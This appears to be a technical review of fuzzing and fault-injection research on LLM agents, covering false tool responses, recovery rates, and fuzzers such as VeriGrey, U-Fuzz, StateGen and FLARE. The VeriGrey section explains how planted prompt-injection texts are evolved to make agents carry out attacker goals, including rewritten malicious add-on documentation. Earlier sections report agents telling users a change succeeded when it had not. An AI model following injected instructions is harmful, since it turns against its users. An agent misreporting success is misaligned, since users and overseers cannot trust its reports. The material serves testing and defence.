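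One of these faults suppresses a change to a flight reservation. The agent requests the change and the tool returns "status: success", but the stored reservation doesn't change. If the agent then looks up the reservation, it sees the old flight. He and colleagues call this counterevidence, meaning information from a reliable source that contradicts the false response.

One agent may look up the reservation before telling the user that the flight has changed. Another may tell the user first and look it up later, and a third may never check. For each run, He and colleagues compared the moment when counterevidence appeared with the agent's first use of the affected fact, in a message or another tool call. These are the results for the suppressed change, counting one run per case and model:

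| Model | Runs | Counterevidence before first use | After first use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| Runs in which the agent adopted the fault | 101 | 17 | 27 | 57 |

An agent adopts the fault when it treats the false response as true, for instance by telling the user that the flight has changed. Agents did this in 101 of the 141 runs. Evidence against the false response appeared in 44 of those 101 runs, in 17 before the agent first used the response and in 27 afterward.

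The last two rows show that agents adopted the fault less often when they had already seen the unchanged reservation (17 of 57 runs) than when they had not (all 84 runs). In those 84 runs, the agent believed a success message that nothing it had seen contradicted. A tester may reasonably expect an agent to verify an important change, but this is a separate requirement from believing the reservation record over the success message. The same fault at the same point tests one or the other, depending on what the agent does next.

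A state-guided fuzzer would give both cases the same label, so its counts for "update/success" would combine agents that didn't check with agents that checked and ignored the result. Separating the counts by model isn't enough, because the same model can behave differently between runs. Of 89 combinations of case and model that He and colleagues ran repeatedly, 11 changed from one timing to another.

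Small details of the interface can also affect the results. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation again. Counterevidence then appeared before first use in none of the 115 runs, down from 54, and adoptions rose from 76 to 115. A fuzzer could record this timing alongside each fault, or start from a transcript that already contains the contradicting information.

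Agents may still fail to use information that is in the transcript, though. Another of the four faults moved the date of a return flight to before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same tool response, so the counterevidence was there from the start, yet agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs. Agents that look up a reservation after changing it may already be checking for errors, which could explain why they did better with the suppressed change. He and colleagues caution that their comparisons by timing don't establish cause and effect.

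A fuzzer also needs a rule for when to judge a run. In 26 of the 27 runs where counterevidence appeared late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false claim by the end. A check of the final message could pass these runs even though the agent had relied on the claim earlier. In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent saw counterevidence first but accepted the false claim anyway, it still endorsed the claim at the end.

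Automating this judgment is difficult. He and colleagues gave a language model the full transcript and a description of the fault, and compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers. The model found 83% of the adoptions, but it also wrongly flagged 16 of the 20 runs on which it gave a verdict and the agent had not adopted the fault. It seems to have detected the fault itself instead of the agent's reliance on it. A fuzzer with such a judge would save many runs as failures even though the agent had behaved correctly.

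### Recovery by type of fault

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models on 400 tasks with four types of fault. A fault returned either an explicit error or a wrong value, and it affected either only the first call to a tool or every call to that tool. An agent can recover from a temporary fault by retrying. If the fault is permanent, the agent has to use another tool or, if there is none, stop and report the problem.

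The researchers also tested a prompt that warned agents about faulty tools and explained what to do. The table shows average recovery across the nine models with this warning, and the share of tasks that two of the models completed with and without it:

| Fault | Average recovery, with warning | Claude Sonnet 4.6, without / with warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without / with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
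| None | – | 77% / – | 71% / – |
| Error, first call only | 81% | 49% / 76% | 60% / 65% |
| Error, every call | 38% | 27% / 40% | 30% / 43% |
| Wrong value, first call only | 28% | 6% / 28% | 7% / 43% |
| Wrong value, every call | 18% | 6% / 25% | 9% / 34% |

Recovery from wrong values was low even though the researchers made those values easy to recognize, with examples such as a negative price and a list of two items with a stated total of ten. Kraishan's altered numbers were much more plausible.

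The warning helped both models considerably with wrong values, but an extra instruction in Kraishan's experiment did not help. It asked the two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, and they detected 59.6% of quiet faults with it, compared with 60.6% without it. The results may differ because Zhu and colleagues' prompt was more specific about what to look for and when to stop, because the errors they injected were more obvious, or because they tested different models.

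Recovery also depends on the options the agent has left. Without the warning, none of the nine models succeeded in more than 9% of the tasks where a tool failed permanently and no other tool could replace it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 6% of these tasks, but in 55% of the tasks that offered a direct substitute. The two sets of tasks were different, so the substitute may not account for the whole gap. A label such as "fare/error" doesn't show whether another fare tool is available, which may affect recovery more than the agent's earlier calls do.

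### Training on injected faults

*PALADIN* offers evidence that models can learn to recover from injected faults. It trained four open models on more than 50,000 runs that included recovery steps. When a tool fails at inference time, the system finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applies the matching recovery action.

The table shows the share of failures from which each model recovered. The second column is for a model trained only on successful runs:

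| Model | Original | Trained on successes | PALADIN without lookup | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.75% | 32.76% | 61.4% | 89.68% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.68% | 33.48% | 73.3% | 94.67% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.87% | 51.37% | 81.2% | 96.08% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.83% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.77% |

For three of the models, training on failures worked much better than training only on successes, even without the lookup. For Llama, training on failures made no difference, and the whole advantage came from the lookup.

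The absolute numbers call for some caution because GPT-5 wrote the recoveries for the training data, simulated the tools and graded the results. Some of the gain may therefore come from models learning the kind of recovery GPT-5 scores highly. The evidence on unfamiliar errors is also hard to judge because the paper's discussion of them repeats figures from the main test.

The training data contain failures at different points in a run, but the developers didn't test whether failures at some points are more useful for training than failures at others. A state-guided method would improve on random placement for training only if such a difference exists.

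### No comparison with random placement

None of these studies compared state-guided placement with random placement. Zhu and colleagues criticize random placement because it makes agents hard to compare fairly, but they tested only their own rule.

The experiments don't show whether faults are more harmful early or late in a run. Gupta doesn't break down the results by position. In Kraishan's data, timeouts and wrong values occurred at a median of step 2, and missing tools and renamed parameters at a median of step 5, so the effect of position is mixed up with the effect of fault type.

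As a first check, researchers could use Kraishan's published transcripts without any new runs. They could test whether an earlier error predicts better than the step number whether the agent notices a wrong value. If half of the 374 runs with a wrong value also had an earlier error, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points. Grouping the runs by tool name would produce much smaller groups, because the tasks use many different tools. The test would also be limited because half of the wrong values occurred by step 2, when the agent had received at most one earlier response from which to build a label.

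## Agent fuzzers that use call sequences or saved states

The fault-injection experiments place faults by a rule fixed in advance, but a few recent agent fuzzers use earlier runs to decide what to test next. VeriGrey is the closest of these to AFLNet. It records the sequence of tools an agent calls and uses that sequence to decide which altered inputs to keep. Two of its developers, Böhme and Roychoudhury, also worked on AFLNet.

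### VeriGrey: call sequences as feedback

*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a tool returns, such as an email or a web page. It plants such instructions, gives the agent an ordinary user task, and checks whether the agent follows them.

To collect its feedback, VeriGrey wraps each tool function in a small logging layer. The wrapper notes the tool's name and arguments, adds them to the run's sequence, runs the tool and passes the result back unchanged. In Python, the tester adds one line at each point where the agent invokes a tool. By tool name, the simplified booking run would become:

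fare → airport → airport → fare → book → invoice

The first fare query failed, but the sequence doesn't show this because VeriGrey records calls and not responses.

If the agent carries out the planted instructions, VeriGrey saves the text as a vulnerability. Otherwise, it keeps the text as a seed only if the run's sequence differs from every earlier one. A seed's energy goes up by one each for a new tool, a new transition between tools, and a new sequence. Suppose a planted text makes the agent request an invoice straight after the fare search. Both tools have appeared in earlier runs, but the transition fare → invoice and the sequence are new, so the text gets two variants. Unlike AFLNet's score, a seed's energy doesn't depend on how often VeriGrey has already tried it.

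It is unclear whether VeriGrey compares two sequences by tool names alone or also by arguments. Zhang and colleagues define a call's label as the tool's name plus its arguments. If the comparison includes the arguments, opening a different file is enough to make a sequence new, and VeriGrey would keep almost every text. If it uses only the names, VeriGrey can't distinguish between the commands a coding agent runs in its command-line tool.

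A language model writes the variants. Its prompt includes the previous text, the calls the agent made in response, and an instruction to connect the new text to the user's task.

### What the feedback adds

The main tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tools. For each of its 97 user tasks, VeriGrey had up to 100 agent runs to achieve an average of 8.7 attack goals. The baseline was a fuzzer that ignores the agent's calls, keeps every variant, alters each one once, and doesn't connect its text to the user's task. The table shows the average share of goals each fuzzer achieved:

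| Model | Baseline | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

VeriGrey differs from this baseline in both its feedback and its way of writing variants, so the gains can't be attributed to the feedback alone. The researchers therefore switched off each feature separately, using GPT-4.1:

| Version | Easy goals | Medium | Hard | All |
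|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 70.7% |
| Without call feedback | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% | 59.6% |
| Without the connection to the user's task | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% | 44.0% |

The feedback added 11.1 percentage points overall and doubled the success rate on hard goals. Zhang and colleagues explain that hard goals usually take more steps, and the feedback favours texts that lead to long sequences of calls. Connecting the text to the user's task added 26.7 points.

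This ablation is the most direct evidence so far that feedback from an agent's calls helps a fuzzer find failures. The benefit appeared within 100 runs, a number AFLNet would complete in about five seconds.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Switching off the feedback may also have removed the list of calls from the language model's prompt. A model given that list can use it to fix the step where the last attempt went wrong, whatever the rule for keeping seeds. Some of the 11.1 points may therefore come from better-informed rewriting instead of better seed selection. The ablation also covers only one model, and the paper does not report how much results varied between repeats.

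VeriGrey also achieved nine of ten attack goals on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, while the baseline achieved six. On the five harder goals, VeriGrey achieved four and the baseline one. In one case, the agent tried twice to follow the planted instructions, using a new command each time, and failed before a later variant succeeded. A seed corpus is meant to preserve such partial progress. But VeriGrey and the baseline differ in both feedback and rewriting, so this comparison again can't separate the effects of the two.

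In a third test, VeriGrey rewrote the documentation of ten malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent. The agent followed the malicious instructions in eight to ten of the rewritten add-ons, depending on the model, and in one of the originals. This test did not include a version of VeriGrey without feedback.

### From planted instructions to faulty responses

VeriGrey chooses which text to alter next, but not where to put it. AgentDojo sets the places where an attacker's text can appear, and in the Gemini CLI test that text always came from the same security-scanning tool. AFLNet's state selection, by contrast, chooses where in the exchange to make a change.

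VeriGrey also has a different purpose. It tests for security flaws, and an agent passes by ignoring the planted text. An agent that receives a timeout or a wrong fare must instead notice the problem and recover from it.

New call sequences are probably a better guide to prompt injection than to faults in general. To carry out an attacker's goal, an agent often has to call tools that the user's task doesn't need, so an unfamiliar call can be a step toward the failure. The paper's test of one defence supports this explanation. VeriGrey's success rate fell from 69.7% to 17.4% on a third of the benchmark when the agent could use only the tools that a model had judged necessary for the user's task.

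VeriGrey's feedback would also suit faults that lead to unusual calls, such as a second booking after a timeout. It would be less useful for faults that leave the sequence of calls unchanged.

### U-Fuzz: restoring an agent's memory before each test

A fuzzer that targets a particular state must be able to return to it. In *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this with persistent memory, the notes an agent keeps between conversations. Their fuzzer, U-Fuzz, looks for cases where the notes are correct but the agent uses them wrongly.

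Each seed is a pair (*M*ₜ, *q*), where *M*ₜ is the content of the agent's memory after *t* interactions and *q* is a question to the agent. U-Fuzz restores *M*ₜ by copying it or, if the memory system doesn't allow that, by replaying the interactions in a new session. It runs the original test and the altered test from separate copies, so a note the agent writes during one can't affect the other.

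U-Fuzz changes either the question or the memory, but not both at once. It can reword the question, or replace it with one about something else in memory or something that isn't there. It can also update a note, delete it, or change an unrelated one. Because U-Fuzz makes each change itself, it can set the expected result before the run. For example, if a user's address changes, the memory system should rank the new address above the old one. The tester then has a failure check that is still valid after the change, which is hard to get for a long booking task.

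U-Fuzz keeps an altered test if the agent retrieves a note that no earlier test had retrieved, or if the top results form a new pattern. It also prioritizes tests where rewording the question changed the ranking of the notes a lot. This feedback comes from what the memory system returns, so it is closer to using tool responses as a signal than VeriGrey's feedback is. U-Fuzz does not use test failures to guide the search.

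The researchers gave each fuzzer 8,000 tests on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, and averaged three repetitions. The table shows the number of distinct failures, with the share of stored notes the tests retrieved at least once in brackets. The "unguided model" is a language model that generates and selects its own tests, and the "coverage-guided" fuzzer keeps and favours tests only for reaching new notes:

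| Memory system | Unguided model | Coverage-guided | U-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 22.0 (47%) | 27.7 (59%) | 45.3 (62%) |
| A-Mem | 29.7 (39%) | 31.3 (54%) | 73.3 (55%) |
| Graphiti | 27.3 (35%) | 30.3 (47%) | 62.0 (46%) |
| MemOS | 26.0 (45%) | 30.0 (65%) | 53.7 (67%) |

The coverage-guided fuzzer reached 36% more notes than the unguided model on average but found only 14% more failures. U-Fuzz reached about as many notes as the coverage-guided fuzzer but found almost twice as many failures. The number of notes reached was therefore a poor predictor of the number of failures found, much as new transitions in AFLNet rarely led to new code. Meng, Tang and colleagues point out that retrieving a note once doesn't show how reliably the agent uses it when the question or the rest of the memory changes.

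The extra feedback may not explain the whole difference. U-Fuzz also follows a schedule that tries each kind of alteration on each seed, and it isn't clear whether the coverage-guided fuzzer did the same. In the ablation, removing any one kind of alteration reduced the number of failures found. The ablation removed the feedback signals only one at a time, so it doesn't measure what U-Fuzz would find without any of them.

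U-Fuzz also worked when it had access only to the agent's answers, not the retrieved notes. It kept tests that produced new kinds of answers, and in 2,000 tests it found more failures than random alteration or an unguided model. This held with both GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These experiments show that a fuzzer can restore part of an agent's state thousands of times and learn from the results. But restoring notes before a new question is simpler than restoring a half-finished booking, which also involves a conversation and the airline's records. The tests are short because each is a single question. If each test were a three-minute booking run, 8,000 would take about 17 days.

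### More varied sequences without a count of failures

StateGen applies a rule like AFLNet's to the test sequence itself. In *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2025) use it to write programming tasks that require several API calls (requests to functions in another program). StateGen starts from a state machine the researchers wrote by hand and builds a sequence one call at a time.

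At each step, StateGen lists the calls that are valid in the current state. If any of them would form a new pair with an earlier call that affected the same data, it chooses among those. Otherwise it picks at random, giving each call the weight

weight = 1/(*ν* + *ε*)

where *ν* is the number of times the pair has already occurred and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A pair that has occurred nine times is therefore about nine times less likely to come up than one that has occurred once. Language models then turn the finished program into written instructions, and the model under test has to write a program that does the same thing.

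For the ablation, the researchers switched off the preference for rare pairs and measured how varied the sequences were. An application with *M* different API calls has *M*² possible ordered pairs, and they measured variety as the share of those pairs that appeared consecutively in at least one program. The full version reached higher coverage sooner. A language model that wrote the programs directly produced the least variety, so testers who let a model choose their faults may also get too little variety.

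Huang, Song and colleagues didn't give the less varied tests to the models, so the ablation can't show whether variety exposed more errors. GPT-4.1, the best of the five models, solved 56% of the 120 tasks in the final benchmark. That score shows the tasks were hard for models of the time, but it doesn't show that the preference for rare pairs made them harder. StateGen also finishes each sequence before the model sees the task, so it can't adjust the sequence in response to the model's mistakes.

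Results for multi-agent applications, in which several agents pass work to each other, are similarly unclear. The fuzzer *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) first reads an application's source code and lists the tasks each agent should perform and the orders in which the agents may act. It then changes settings such as an agent's underlying model, its temperature or the starting order. If a test covers a new item on either list, FLARE becomes more likely to choose the same seed and type of change again.

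FLARE found 56 functional failures and five crashes in 16 applications. The three baseline fuzzers found two to six crashes each, but they could detect only crashes. FLARE covered 96.9% of the allowed orders, compared with 87.4% for the best baseline, and covered about as much of the agents' individual tasks as the best baseline did. The evaluation did not include a version of FLARE without the feedback.

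When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro inside FLARE, coverage of the allowed orders fell from 96.9% to 90.6%, but the number of functional failures found rose from 56 to 67. They credit Gemini's better analysis of the logs. The ability to recognize failures may therefore have affected the count more than coverage did.

Only VeriGrey's ablation turns off feedback from call sequences and counts the failures still found. The result supports the idea that new sequences can lead to failures, at least when the failure itself requires unusual calls. The StateGen and FLARE results show more variety, but not how that variety affects failures.

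### Choosing a response from a state graph

None of these fuzzers infers a graph of an agent's states and uses it to choose which tool response to corrupt. I found no other system that does this, though one may exist.

Several projects have parts of such a system. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) builds a graph from recorded runs, with actions as the nodes and tool output on the arrows between them, but uses it to predict whether an agent's next action is a mistake. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) measures how much of a declared graph of agents and tools a test suite exercises. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) corrupts tool calls, but selects them by task, tool name, call position and a fixed random seed.

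Getting an agent to a chosen point seems feasible. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) revises the user's request after each run until the agent follows a chosen chain of tools. This raised the share of chains it could reach from 27% to 95%.

Fuzzers that test the tools rather than the agent don't yet track state across calls. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) tested tools on 273 Model Context Protocol servers and confirmed 253 bugs in 118 of them. It tests one call at a time, so it can miss a bug that appears only after an earlier call creates or changes something. The researchers leave stateful fuzzing to future work. They suggest linking tools when one tool's output matches another's argument, as a booking number links the booking tool to the invoice tool, but they consider choosing useful sequences in large tool collections an open problem. An agent fuzzer has an advantage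 because the agent produces plausible sequences by itself, much as the real client does for BLEEM.

Two of ToFu's practical results also apply to agent fuzzers. During testing, some tools deleted files outside their workspace or closed terminal sessions that didn't belong to them, so the tester needs an isolated environment as well as a way to restore the agent. Three runs with the same settings also reported between 427 and 436 candidate bugs each, but only 342 appeared in all three. If only one of two agent fuzzers finds a failure, that difference may therefore be due to chance.
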